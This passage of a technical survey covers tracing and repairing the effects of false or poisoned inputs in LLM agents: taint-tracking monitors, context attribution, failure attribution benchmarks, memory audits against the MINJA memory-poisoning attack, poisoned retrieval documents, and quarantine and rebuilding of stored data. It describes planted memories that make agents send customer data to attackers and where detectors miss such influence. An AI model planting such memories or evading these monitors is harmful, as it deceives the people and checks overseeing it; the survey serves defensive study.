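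This reduces over-tainting but adds a risk of under-tainting, since the estimate may be wrong. A cautious system could discard the original answer and use the one generated from D2 alone, which D1 can't have affected. The record should still list both documents so that engineers can trace errors later. An engineer who learns that D1 was false may want to repeat the comparison instead of trusting an estimate from months earlier.

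### Labels on individual fields

Labels can also be more precise about the data that enter a call. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes the Agentic Reference Monitor, a program between an agent and its tools that can refuse any tool call. It ranks data in five levels of trust, which from lowest to highest are tool descriptions, untrusted tool results, trusted tool results, user input and system instructions. Data with several sources get the lowest level among all their direct and indirect sources.

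The monitor can give each field of a structured result its own level. In Chinaei's example, a contact record has a trusted name and an untrusted email address, so the agent may use the name but may not send mail to the address. A supplier record might contain a price from the firm's own contract and a defect rate from X. The agent could quote the price freely, but C1 would be untrusted because it also uses the defect rate. Someone has to set the level for each field, or every field inherits the level of the whole record.

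The graph also includes refused calls, because an agent can learn from a refusal. For instance, it may learn that a protected file exists and later disclose this without having read the file. The monitor links each refusal to the next tool call and blocks that call. Chinaei acknowledges that this timing-based rule will sometimes block a harmless call and will miss effects that appear later.

The test used three hand-built scenarios, one each for refused calls, influence over several steps and mixed fields. The monitor blocked all three, in under a millisecond each, and a simpler version without the graph missed all three. The test used no language model, and Chinaei built each scenario so that one feature would decide the result. It therefore doesn't measure how often the monitor would raise false alarms in ordinary work.

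The monitor also requires a list of the data that went into each tool call. A researcher can supply that list for a hand-built scenario, but in a real run a model writes the arguments, so the software must either list everything in the context or estimate which data the model used.

### Searching for traces after the run

NeuroTaint, the system that Cai and colleagues built, makes such estimates from the log of a finished run. The user first lists the tools that bring in outside text, called *sources*, and the tools that could do harm, such as sending email or running code, called *sinks*. NeuroTaint builds a graph of the tool calls and saves each label with any text that enters memory, so a session days later can recover it. For each call to a sink, it then compares the arguments with every source connected to that call:

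| Check | Method | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | Looks for a unique code that the software added to the source text | Exact copying |
| Shared text | Measures the longest sequence common to both, as a share of the shorter text, with a usual threshold of 0.15 | Partial copying |
| Meaning | Turns both texts into lists of numbers and compares them, with a threshold of 0.60, or 0.85 for retrieved memories | Rewording |
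| Meaning in pieces | Does the same for a few sentences of the source at a time | A reworded sentence from a long page |

If all four checks find nothing, NeuroTaint replaces the source in the log with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found". It then asks a model whether the agent would still have made the same call, and reports an influence if the answer is no. In Cai and colleagues' prompt, the model only predicts what the agent would have done, and it also supplies its own confidence score.

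The order of the checks could cause trouble in the purchasing example. O1, D1 and the price list all name the supplier X, and this match might be enough to link O1 to both documents. NeuroTaint would then skip the last check, the one that tests whether the agent would have ordered from X without D1.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent. A source was meant to influence a sink in half of them. NeuroTaint found 187 of those 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms. A comparison program based on Fides, which mostly looks for a path from source to sink, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. The audit took a quarter of a second per run on average.

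NeuroTaint missed 13 cases, ten of them because the wording had changed too much, often over several steps. Most of its false alarms came from outputs on the same topic as the source, or from facts that the model could have known anyway. Similarity of meaning is especially weak evidence for numbers. A check based on it would probably rate a page that gives X's defect rate as 2% as almost identical to one that gives it as 20%.

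The comparison somewhat favors NeuroTaint. Its creators designed the scenarios around the three kinds of influence it looks for, whereas Fides is meant to block actions while an agent runs. In four of the 20 frameworks, the Fides program flagged nothing, which may be due more to the setup than to the method. On an existing benchmark where the only question is whether the agent did something unsafe, the two programs scored almost the same.

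The model running the agent also affected the scores. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint found only 54.7% of the intended influences. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger model often stopped an attack before it reached a sink, leaving no influence to find.

### Removing one input at a time

A more direct way to measure influence is to run the model call again without one input and see whether the answer changes. Because a model may give different answers to the same prompt, each version needs several runs. Testing each of 30 retrieved passages this way, with five runs per removed passage, takes 150 calls, plus a few with the full prompt for comparison.

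Repeated information can defeat this method. Suppose two web pages in the prompt both give the false defect rate, and the model recommends X if it reads either one:

| Pages in the prompt | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Both | X |
| First only | X |
| Second only | X |
| Neither | Y |

When two pages repeat the same information, removing only one of them doesn't change the result, so the test gives both an influence of zero, although together they decide the result. Removing passages two at a time would detect this, but it would still miss information repeated on three pages, and testing all 435 pairs of 30 passages would take 2,175 calls, or five per pair.

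A provenance record offers a solution that takes fewer calls. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), which sets out rules for judging whether an agent used a memory, counts identical copies in the same input as a single source. Content hashes can identify these copies, and parent links can identify reworded ones. M1 and a later note based on it both trace back to D1, so an engineer can remove them together. If the 30 passages come from only 12 origins, testing all the origins takes 60 calls instead of 150.

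Even then, the answer may remain unclear, because the model may have gotten the information from its training or another instruction. *Delivered, Not Used* leaves such cases undetermined and notes the competing source or missing evidence.

When the correct value is known, replacing the false one is often a better test than removing it. Without C1, the model might still choose X by comparing the list prices, as in the last section. If 50 replaces 40.82, the model has the information it needs to choose Y. If it still recommends X, the false cost may not have been the reason for its original choice.

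### Context attribution

*Context attribution* methods score each part of a prompt by its effect on the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes about half the sentences at random, then measures how probable the model makes the original answer from what remains, without generating a new answer. After a few dozen of these tests, it fits a simple formula with one score per sentence, adjusted so that most scores are zero. This takes far fewer tests than removing every sentence in a long document one by one, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services restrict.

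Random removal can detect repeated information, though the signal weakens with each additional copy. Suppose the wrong answer appears whenever the prompt contains at least one copy of the falsehood. A given copy then makes a difference only if all the others are missing. With *k* copies and a 50% chance of removing each, this happens with probability (1/2)^(*k*−1). The probability is 1/2 for two copies but only 1/16 for five, so a small number of tests could easily miss the effect. Grouping copies by origin also helps here.

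Newer methods are designed to require less computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses a model's attention weights, the internal numbers that control how much each token draws on earlier ones. Removal tests on example prompts show which weights are useful, so new prompts don't need their own tests. *TracLLM* (2025) handles long contexts by scoring large groups of text, keeping the most influential groups and dividing them further.

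Other methods work inside a running agent. Chinaei describes CausalArmor, which applies leave-one-out tests to sensitive actions. It cleans the context only when an untrusted passage influences the action more than the user's request does. *AgentSentry* (2026) stops when a tool result enters the context and reruns the next step with different versions of the input, keeping the rest of the agent's state fixed. Both methods need extra model calls while the user waits.

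Each of these scores describes influence on one answer from one model. A sentence that the answer relied on can have a high score whether it is true or false. The next section covers how an investigator can use these scores to find the source of an error.

### What a summary carries over

Summaries are particularly hard to check because they can keep the effect of a text after losing its recognisable wording. Wang, Goyal and colleagues tested this in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (May 2026), using hostile language in simulated discussion threads. They ran each of 200 threads twice with GPT-4o-mini, once with a hostile agent replying first and once with a constructive one. The later agents had the same neutral instructions in both versions, and a model kept a running summary of the discussion for them.

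An automatic classifier scored each text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the usual threshold. Every summary scored below 0.5, so a filter using that threshold would have flagged none of them. The summaries averaged 0.085 after a hostile reply and 0.0007 after a constructive one. Yet later messages were more toxic in the hostile threads, averaging 0.141 compared with 0.001 in the constructive threads.

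In that test, the later agents also received the message they were answering, so the influence could also have reached them through that message. When they had only the summary, the gap was still 0.097. The average shift over all later messages was much smaller, at 0.012.

The researchers then compared cleaning the summary with cleaning the messages before anything summarized them:

| What the researchers cleaned | Remaining gap |
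|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.140 |
| The summary, by rewriting flagged text | 0.086 |
| Each message before it entered the transcript and summary, by deleting flagged text | 0.0004 |
| The same, by rewriting flagged text | 0.0006 |

They conclude that cleaning must come before summarizing. This makes sense because a filter can recognise an insult more easily than the faint hostility left in a summary of it. However, cleaning the messages also removed hostile text that the next agent would have read directly, so the table overstates the benefit of cleaning earlier.

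With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was only 0.015 before cleaning. Cleaning the summary reduced it to 0.003, and cleaning the transcript reduced it to 0.005. The difference between these two results is within the margin of error, so this test doesn't show that cleaning at the earlier point is better.

The paper's supporting claim that at least 99% of summaries would pass even with a threshold of 0.03 can't be right as stated. If it were, and if no summary scored above 0.5, the average score could be at most about 0.035, which is below the 0.085 reported for the hostile threads. A stricter threshold might therefore have caught more than the paper suggests. The experiment also covers only toxicity, so it shows how this can happen but not how often false facts have the same effect.

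For the purchasing agent, the equivalent would be a summary that calls X "a dependable supplier" because of the false defect rate. Nothing in that phrase looks suspicious, so editing S1 is riskier than writing it again from corrected inputs.

*ConsistencyGate* (2026) proposes checking each new memory against its source before saving it. The usual tests for what to save, such as relevance and novelty, can't catch an invented fact, because a wrong graduation year is just as relevant as the right one. Like the earlier check of extracted figures against their page, this would catch a misreading but not the supplier's lie.

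### Warning the model about its own context

A simpler defence is to tell the agent that its stored context may be unreliable. In August 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* reported that warning an agent that its context came from another agent had cut one class of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. It credited the work to Shub Argha of Arcade.dev, which makes software for AI agents.

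The figures come from a summary of *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, a talk by Argha scheduled for a conference in San Jose in October 2026. The summary attributes the drop in "controlled testing" to "trust preambles", which are notices from the server that another agent wrote the context and that it may be out of date. It doesn't name the model or the task, define contamination or give the number of trials. The two percentages match 8 out of 9 and 3 out of 9 with the extra decimals cut off, so the test may have been very small, although larger numbers would also fit.

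Even if the result holds, a third of the contamination remained. The Foundation itself called the warning "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary". Argha's talk summary lists other measures, including a record of who wrote each entry and when, hashes that show whether a file has since changed, and a risk rating for each write.

A notice would plausibly have some effect, because the wording around a memory can change what an agent does. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) found that the way a memory describes the owner of a password or key affects whether an agent misuses it for another person's account. But a notice is only text in the prompt, so the model may ignore it, and a later summary may drop it. In their survey, Wang and colleagues argue that memories should carry different levels of trust depending on whether they came from a user, a tool, another agent or the agent's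 own reflection. This requires the record of a memory's origin to survive each rewriting.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes keeping that information outside the text. Its software stores each memory's source, trust level and history of changes where the model can't rewrite them. A memory derived from outside material can still inform the agent but can't by itself authorise a purchase. Under this rule, next quarter's agent could read M1 but would need some other authority before ordering from X again.

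## Finding the source of a bad output

When one part in five turns out to be faulty, the firm knows that order O1 was a mistake but not why. Tracing the order back leads to the web page D1, the registry entry D2 and the price list D3. An investigator then has to work out which of them caused the mistake.

One way is to check each document against outside evidence. The firm can inspect the delivered parts, ask the registry about the certificate and compare the price list with the invoice. Another is to replay the run without one of the documents, with the ordering tool switched off, and see whether the agent still chooses supplier X:

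| Document | Outside check | Likely result of a replay without it |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | The defect rate is false | Unclear, since the agent may still choose X for its lower list price |
| D2 | Correct | X, because D1 also mentions the certificate |
| D3 | Correct | No comparison of costs, because the agent has no prices |

Removing D3 in a replay disrupts the run most, even though D3 is correct, because replays measure only influence. Outside checks find errors, but some of those errors, such as an old address on D1, made no difference. The investigator is looking for a document that is both false and influential. For D1, the clearest replay keeps the page and changes its 2% to 20%.

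An investigator can check all the documents if there are only three, but with 300 it makes sense to start with those that supplied the kind of fact that went wrong, have no independent support, or come from somebody who gained from the error. D1 fits all three descriptions.

### Why the log is not enough

The log can't show what the agent would have done without D1, because that run never took place. Even so, many studies of agent failure ask a person or a model to read a finished log and name the cause.

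Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that such a reader can't tell a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. They cite MAST, a list of 14 failure types drawn from 150 runs. The MAST study found that agents often failed to check their work in successful runs too.

Their own example comes from a benchmark of attacks on agents. After they adjusted for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, the data showed no clear difference between attack routes. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but the benchmark also used that route in 84.6% of the tasks they could classify.

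Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to restore the agent to its state just before the suspected cause, change only that cause and let the agent continue. Several existing methods do roughly this, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no report of how faithfully the replays reproduce the original run for any method they reviewed.

### Naming the step that went wrong

*Failure attribution* is the use of a failed run's log to identify the agent and step responsible, often in a run involving several agents. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two usual scores for these methods. *Step accuracy* is how often a method identifies the right step, and *agent accuracy* is how often the step it identifies belongs to the right agent, even if the step itself is wrong.

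*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which people had marked the decisive mistake. In the first published results, models identified the step where the mistake occurred in 25.5% of runs on one part of the benchmark and 8.8% on the other. They had trouble finding one detail in a long log. Reading the log piece by piece improved their accuracy on the step, but they needed more of the surrounding conversation to identify the agent responsible.

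*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer methods and models on 126 of these runs. The best method named the right step 45.2% of the time, compared with 11.9% for random guessing.

Smaller, specialised models can also do well. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 2,500 failed runs with marked steps. Its creators reported that it was more accurate on Who&When than much larger models. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports better step accuracy than methods based on language models, in 79% less time than the fastest of them. TRAIL, another well-known benchmark, tests whether a method can find every error in a run, as *DCFA* (2026) explains, so its scores can't be compared with these.

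Which step counts as decisive also depends on the definition. *DCFA* defines it as the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest point after which every possible continuation fails. In the purchasing run, the decisive step under the first definition is the one where the agent accepted the defect rate from D1. Under the second, it is the order itself, because the agent could still have checked the rate until then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that correcting any one of several steps may be enough to prevent a failure.

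A method can also score well without reading the log. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time in their tests. Most of the agents in the runs they collected had given up early, and by convention the label for such a run marks the point where the agent gave up, at or near the end. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did little better than chance.

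### Judging a diagnosis by whether it works

Canale and Soulis (2026) used no labels in *ReplayRCA*. They simulated the back office of an online shop, where agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock, and collected 62 runs on tasks that the agents failed repeatedly. Another model reads each failed run, picks one step and proposes a different action. The software restores the exact state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times with the new action and five times with the original one, because the agent might succeed on another try anyway. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

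Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. But the sample was too small to distinguish the models reliably, and there were five failures that no model corrected. Restarting from a random step without changing anything led to success 27.7% of the time, so crediting a method with every success that followed its correction would overstate how well it works.

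Correcting a step near the source of an error can be worse than correcting nothing. In one run, nine models replaced the same email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five tries, compared with one of five with the original email. A tenth model instead changed a refund at step 42, and the agent then failed all five tries, compared with three successes in five with the original refund.

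Diagnoses also vary from one attempt to the next. When Canale and Soulis gave GPT-6 Luna the same 62 runs again, it picked the same step for 74% of them.

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a repair can be good without revealing the source of the error. In the purchasing run, a model could get full marks by changing the last action to an order from Y. The false defect rate would still be in E1, and no one would suspect D1.

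### Auditing a memory store

When an agent acts on a stored memory, the investigator has to find out which one was responsible. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, rank memories by combining two measures:

- *Causal effect.* The software removes one memory, repeats the request and checks whether the harmful result disappears. If there were several harmful results, it adds up the scores.
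- *Inconsistency.* The software links memories with similar meanings in a graph, and a small language model judges whether linked memories contradict each other. A memory that contradicts close neighbours gets a high score.

The software puts both measures on a common scale and combines them:

```
suspicion = 0.6 × causal effect + 0.4 × inconsistency
```

It then deletes the highest-ranked memories. A memory with the maximum causal effect and half the maximum inconsistency scores 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. One that contradicts its neighbours but didn't affect the result can score at most 0.4.

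Tan and colleagues tested this on MINJA, the attack that plants memories through ordinary requests, in a question-answering task and a shopping task. Poisoned entries made up 20% of the memory store in the first task and 15% in the second. The attack success rates for GPT-4o were:

| Method of deletion | Question answering | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Random | 74.0% | 87.3% |
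| By causal effect alone | 32.0% | 48.3% |
| By inconsistency alone | 46.0% | 47.2% |
| By both | 0% | 0% |

The two measures worked much better together than separately. With DeepSeek, 10% of the question-answering attacks still succeeded, although another table in the paper gives 0% for the same share of poisoned memories.

The perfect results depend on the settings. In question answering with GPT-4o, reducing the weight on causal effect from 0.6 to 0.4 let 34% of attacks succeed, and raising it to 0.8 let 29% succeed. An engineer with a different memory store wouldn't know the best weight in advance.

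The method also failed when more of the memories were poisoned. With GPT-4o, attacks still succeeded after deletion 60% of the time in question answering, where a quarter of the store was poisoned, and 86.7% of the time in shopping, where 24% was. At these levels, poisoned memories support one another, so removing one changes little, and they no longer look unusual.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may delete useful memories, but they don't report how many sound memories it deleted. In question answering, an attack fails only if the agent answers correctly, so the low attack success rates suggest that enough useful memories survived for those questions. The results don't show whether the agent got worse at other tasks.

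The tests used only one attack, MINJA. They didn't cover attackers who adapt to the audit, memories from web pages or documents, or honest errors. The software also needs a definition of harm. In the shopping test, it counted a run as harmful only if the agent bought the product the attacker wanted. The purchasing firm could define harm as "orders from X", but only after the faulty parts had arrived.

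The memory note M1 might be difficult to find this way if every note about the part favours X, because none of them would contradict it. If later runs have saved more notes like it, the firm would need parent links to find them and remove them together. If it lacks parent links but keeps snapshots of the store, it can look for the session in which the claim first appeared. Yang and colleagues similarly compared snapshots to separate an original poisoned entry from later copies.

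### Predicting the result of a replay

Testing every retrieved memory is slow because each replay repeats the rest of the task. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use replays only to train a smaller model. For each memory in the training runs, they had a model remove anything suspicious while keeping the useful facts. They compared how the agent behaved with the original and cleaned versions, repeated the comparison three times and took the majority result. A 7-billion-parameter model learned from these comparisons to score new memories without replay.

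One test used MPBench, the benchmark of planted memories, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. About 4% of the memories had a harmful effect. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless memories, DriftGuard found 55% of the harmful ones. Claude Opus 5, given a few examples, found 40%.

In a set of 1,000 memories, 41 of them harmful, DriftGuard would flag about 23 harmful memories and 96 harmless ones. These flags would help an investigator decide which memories to replay first, but they would be a poor basis for deleting memories.

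Judging memories by their wording can also lead an investigator to blame the wrong one. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that books a flight and sends the customer's details to an attacker. One of the memories it retrieves looks suspicious but has no effect, while the harmful one looks like a routine note about payment and contains the attacker's address.

### From a wrong answer to a retrieved passage

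Systems that answer questions from a document collection pose a similar problem. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposed giving users a button to report wrong answers. Each report starts a search for the texts that produced the answer.

A bad output sometimes comes from the model itself rather than from a document. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) checks for this by asking the model the same question without any documents. If the model gives the same wrong answer, the paper attributes the error to the model. This is a sensible first check, but a poisoned document could independently produce the same answer, so someone should still inspect the documents. The paper also warns that an attacker could file false reports to get sound documents removed.

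*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes software that tries to find the exact words responsible for a bad output. The software saves the text that went into each prompt. After a complaint, it hides short stretches of that text and reruns the question to see which ones the wrong answer depends on. In tests with six models and five kinds of attack, it balanced finding planted text and sparing sound text better than the other methods compared.

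If the false rate on D1 was a typing error, this would let the firm withdraw the rate and keep the certificate.

### Looking for patterns in the run

An investigator may also want to find bad runs before anyone complains. If a planted memory causes an agent to send private data to an attacker, the agent must have loaded the memory before sending the data. The tool log shows this sequence if the agent fetches memories through a tool call, but not if the software adds them to the prompt automatically.

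Harmless runs often follow the same sequence as attacks. Suppose one run in 100 is an attack, and a detector catches every attack but also flags a quarter of harmless runs. In 10,000 runs, it would flag 100 attacks and 2,475 harmless runs, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real. The same problem arises with the purchasing agent, because its run next quarter would read M1 and then place an order whether or not M1 was sound.

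Naagarajan and Streif tested more general signs of failure on 660 customer-service runs. They measured how often each sign ranked a failed run above a successful one; guessing would score 0.5. Number of steps scored 0.716, and how far the model's internal activity differed from that in successful runs scored 0.787. A language model asked to judge each run called 99% of them failures. They recommend using such signs to choose runs for review.

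The length of a run can also make a more elaborate detector look better than it is. Zhao and colleagues added information about which steps depended on which, and this seemed to improve detection on coding tasks by 0.147 on the same scale. The gain disappeared when they controlled more fully for run length.

Such detectors would probably miss the purchasing error because it doesn't change the agent's steps. Even after a correct alarm, the investigator would have to find the source.

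### Several causes at once

Removing one source at a time can miss a falsehood that two sources share. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles interacting causes by calculating *Shapley values*, which are used in game theory to divide credit. A cause's Shapley value is the average difference it makes when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the causes.

In the earlier case of two web pages that both give the false defect rate, whichever page comes first changes the output, so each gets a score of 1/2.

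Now suppose only one page gives the false defect rate, but the price list is also wrong and X really charges 45. With both errors, X's cost is 40/0.98 = 40.82, so the agent chooses X. Correcting only the price gives 45/0.98 = 45.92, and correcting only the defect rate gives 40/0.80 = 50. Either correction is enough to make the agent choose Y. Whichever error is added second switches the agent's choice to X, so each error again gets 1/2.

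The scores are the same in both cases, but the firm would have had to correct both false pages to prevent the order, while correcting either the false rate or the false price would have been enough. An investigator can tell the cases apart by replaying the run with each error on its own.

Testing every combination soon takes too much computation, so methods usually test a sample. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that *Causal Agent Replay* has been validated only on two synthetic models, so its accuracy on real runs is unknown.

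### When replays disagree

A replay may change the result by chance. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several replacements for a step and counts the step as a cause if at least one of them turns failure into success. Suppose each rerun had a 27.7% chance of success with nothing replaced, the average for random restarts in *ReplayRCA*. If five replacements had no effect, at least one of the five reruns would still succeed about 80% of the time. An investigator therefore also needs to rerun the unchanged version several times.

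Restoring the original state can also fail to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random, then continued from each one with a fixed set of rules instead of a model. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

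The saved states didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original. An investigator who had compared the copies only with each other would have missed the problem. The differences never changed the final result in this test, but the researchers didn't measure what would happen with a model making the decisions.

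Many firms use models on another company's servers, where an exact replay may be impossible. They can still run the agent many times with and without the change and compare how often it chooses X.

### When a source has changed

The replay has to use the copy of D1 that the agent originally read, because X may have corrected its web page by the time the parts arrive. If the replay fetches the live page instead, the agent reads 20% and chooses Y, and the investigator might dismiss the original order as a random mistake.

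The same applies to memory searches. If the replay repeats the search after removing a note, another note may take its place, and the investigator can't tell whether the removal or the replacement changed the result. Tan and colleagues had to repeat the search in their shopping test because the list of retrieved memories wasn't available.

If nobody kept a copy of D1, the investigator can instead change 2% to 20% in E1 and replay the later steps. If the agent then chooses Y, the false figure probably caused the order. But the investigator still won't know whether the page gave the wrong figure or the model misread it.

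## Withdrawing and rebuilding stored data

Once an investigator has traced the faulty parts to the false defect rate on D1, the firm has to stop its agents from using anything that came from that figure. It then has to decide which of those artifacts to rebuild, because the agents may still need some of them.

### Quarantine before repair

An engineer can quarantine the affected set in four steps:

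1. Trace forward from D1 to find the affected set, which contains D1, E1, E2, C1, S1, M1 and O1.
2. Block every way for an agent to retrieve these artifacts, including searches, caches and direct lookups.
3. Keep the blocked artifacts and their links where investigators can read them.
4. Check each artifact or its replacement, and release only what passes.

The second step can be done by hiding data instead of deleting it. In the reference software for *memorywire*, the proposed common format for memory operations, each memory has a field for its deletion time, and searches skip any memory where this field has a value. An engineer can hide a memory by filling in the field and restore it by clearing the field. The software's recovery tool hides memories this way by default, and it can first list what it would hide.

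Some memory systems make even this difficult. Cognee, one of five systems that *memorywire* connects to, doesn't tell outside programs which identifier it has given a new memory. A program that saved M1 there couldn't later withdraw only M1.

Besides hiding the saved copy of D1, the engineer has to block the page's address until X corrects the rate. Otherwise, an agent could fetch the live page and read the same false rate again.

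All this has to happen before any repair. Suppose an engineer starts work at 10:00 and another purchasing run begins five minutes later:

| Time | If the engineer repairs first | If the engineer withdraws first |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Lists the affected set and starts correcting E1 | Lists the affected set and blocks all of it |
| 10:05 | The new run reads M1, orders from X and saves a second note, M2 | The new run finds no note on this part and asks the buyer |
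| 10:10 | Replaces M1 with a note in favour of Y | Replaces M1 with a note in favour of Y |
| Result | M2 still favours X, and it isn't on the engineer's list | The store holds only the new note |

Blocking first still leaves a small gap, because a run that read M1 at 9:59 has the note in its context and can save M2 at 10:05 despite the block. The engineer therefore has to stop such runs or let them finish, then trace forward from D1 again.

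The drawback of blocking artifacts is that agents can't use them until they are repaired. When Zhao and colleagues removed blocking from their repair method, MEMOREPAIR, repairs took about half as long, but agents could use every affected artifact until the repair finished. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes Zep Agent Skills, a system that records which past runs support each skill. If somebody deletes one of those runs, the system removes the dependent skills from search until someone repairs them.

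### Truth maintenance

AI researchers worked on a version of this problem in the 1970s. Their programs would assume something, draw conclusions from it, and later discover that the assumption was false. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, which stores each belief together with its *justifications*. A justification is a set of other beliefs that are jointly enough to support it. For the purchasing example, the system would store these:

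```
E1  because of D1
E2  because of D1
E2  because of D2
C1  because of E1 and E3
S1  because of C1, E2 and E3
M1  because of S1
```

A belief is "in" while at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" when none does. If D1 goes out, E1, C1, S1 and M1 also go out, but E2 stays in. Setting D1 to zero in the provenance polynomials gives the same result.

A belief that goes out stays in the system with its justifications, much like an artifact in quarantine. If the firm later finds that D1 was right and that somebody had measured the wrong parts, the system can restore all four beliefs without repeating the reasoning.

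Doyle also allowed a justification to depend on the absence of a belief, so supplier Z in the earlier example becomes eligible again as soon as the false recall notice is withdrawn.

Doyle's procedure can handle beliefs that support each other in a loop, because it works much like delete and rederive in a database. It sets aside every belief that might depend on a changed one, then restores only those supported from outside that group.

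Johan de Kleer's version, published in 1986, labels each belief with the smallest sets of assumptions that support it. Database theory calls these sets minimal witnesses. An engineer can find what would remain if D1 and D2 were both false by crossing out every set that contains either one. The system also records combinations of assumptions that can't all be true, such as D1 and a test report that gives a defect rate of 20%, and drops any set that contains such a combination. However, the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of assumptions.

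Both systems assume that the reasoning program reports its justifications correctly. A language model doesn't do this, so the safe choice is to count everything in its context as one joint justification. Truth maintenance also only decides which existing beliefs to keep, so after withdrawing a summary that recommends X, it can't write a new one that recommends Y.

### How MEMOREPAIR rebuilds an artifact

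MEMOREPAIR covers rebuilding as well as withdrawal. A repair starts with one of three events:

- *Delete*: a source has to go, and nothing replaces it.
- *Correct*: a new version replaces a false one.
- *Migrate*: a tool has changed, so procedures written for the old version may no longer work.

After a deletion, repairs can use only artifacts outside the affected set. After a correction, they can also use the new version, and after a migration, they have to work with the changed tool. The event in the example is a correction, because the firm measures the delivered parts and replaces D1 with a corrected copy that gives 20%.

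The software withdraws the whole affected set and then assigns each descendant one of four repair modes:

| Mode | When it applies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute | Software can reproduce the result exactly | C1 becomes 40/0.80 = 50 |
| Regenerate | A model has to rewrite a summary or procedure, and enough sound material remains | S1 |
| Adjust parameters | The skill is in a model's weights | None |
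| Remove | No other mode applies | None of the five artifacts below |

The section on training data covers changes to a model's weights. O1 is an order, which the firm can't undo by editing its own memory. That leaves five candidates for repair: E1, E2, C1, S1 and M1.

Each replacement must pass a check suited to its type. The software may rerun a calculation to see whether the result is the same, test a rewritten skill on old tasks, or try a procedure in a sandbox, which is an isolated copy of the system. It releases a replacement only if every repaired artifact that the replacement depends on has also passed. If the new S1 fails its check, M1 stays in quarantine even if the new note looks reasonable.

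### Choosing what to rebuild

Some repairs are not worth making. MEMOREPAIR gives each candidate a value *w* and a cost *c*, and calculates the net value of a repair as *w* − λ*c*, where λ (lambda) sets how heavily cost counts. The software looks for the set with the highest total net value, but it can include an artifact only if it also includes everything that artifact depends on.

Here are some invented figures for the purchasing example:

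| Artifact | Needs | Value | Cost | Net value at λ = 0.5 | Net value at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | None of the others | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| E2 | None of the others | 1 | 4 | −1 | −3 |
| C1 | E1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S1 | C1, E2 | 1 | 3 | −0.5 | −2 |
| M1 | S1 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |

E2 takes a lot of work because somebody has to contact the registry, while recalculating C1 takes almost none. M1 is the most valuable because future runs will read it.

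At λ = 0.5, the firm could rebuild only E1 and C1, for a total net value of 1.5. M1 would add 2.5, but it depends on S1, which depends on E2, and both S1 and E2 have negative net values. Rebuilding all five is still the best choice, with a total of 0.5 − 1 + 1 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 2.5.

At λ = 1, all five together total −2, and the best choice is E1 and C1, which total 1. E1 adds nothing by itself, but C1 depends on it. The best choice switches from all five to E1 and C1 at λ = 0.625, where their totals (7 − 9λ and 2 − λ) are equal.

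Comparing every possible set is easy with five artifacts but impossible with 50, which have about 10¹⁵ subsets. Zhao and colleagues use a known shortcut that turns the choice into a *minimum cut* problem. One draws a network of pipes between a source and a sink, and looks for the pipes with the lowest total capacity that would stop all flow if someone cut them. At λ = 0.5, the network looks like this:

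```
source → E1   0.5          E2 → sink   1
source → C1   1            S1 → sink   0.5
source → M1   2.5

C1 → E1,  S1 → C1,  S1 → E2,  M1 → S1     unlimited
```

Artifacts with positive net values get a pipe from the source, and those with negative net values get a pipe to the sink. The pipes for the "needs" column are unlimited, so the minimum cut never includes them.

Flow can reach the sink only from M1, through S1 and E2. Cutting the pipe into M1, which has a capacity of 2.5, would stop the flow and means giving up the note. Cutting the two pipes into the sink would also stop it and means accepting the losses for S1 and E2. Their combined capacity is only 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so this is the minimum cut. The positive values add up to 4, so the best total is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, the same as before. Standard algorithms find the minimum cut quickly even in large networks.

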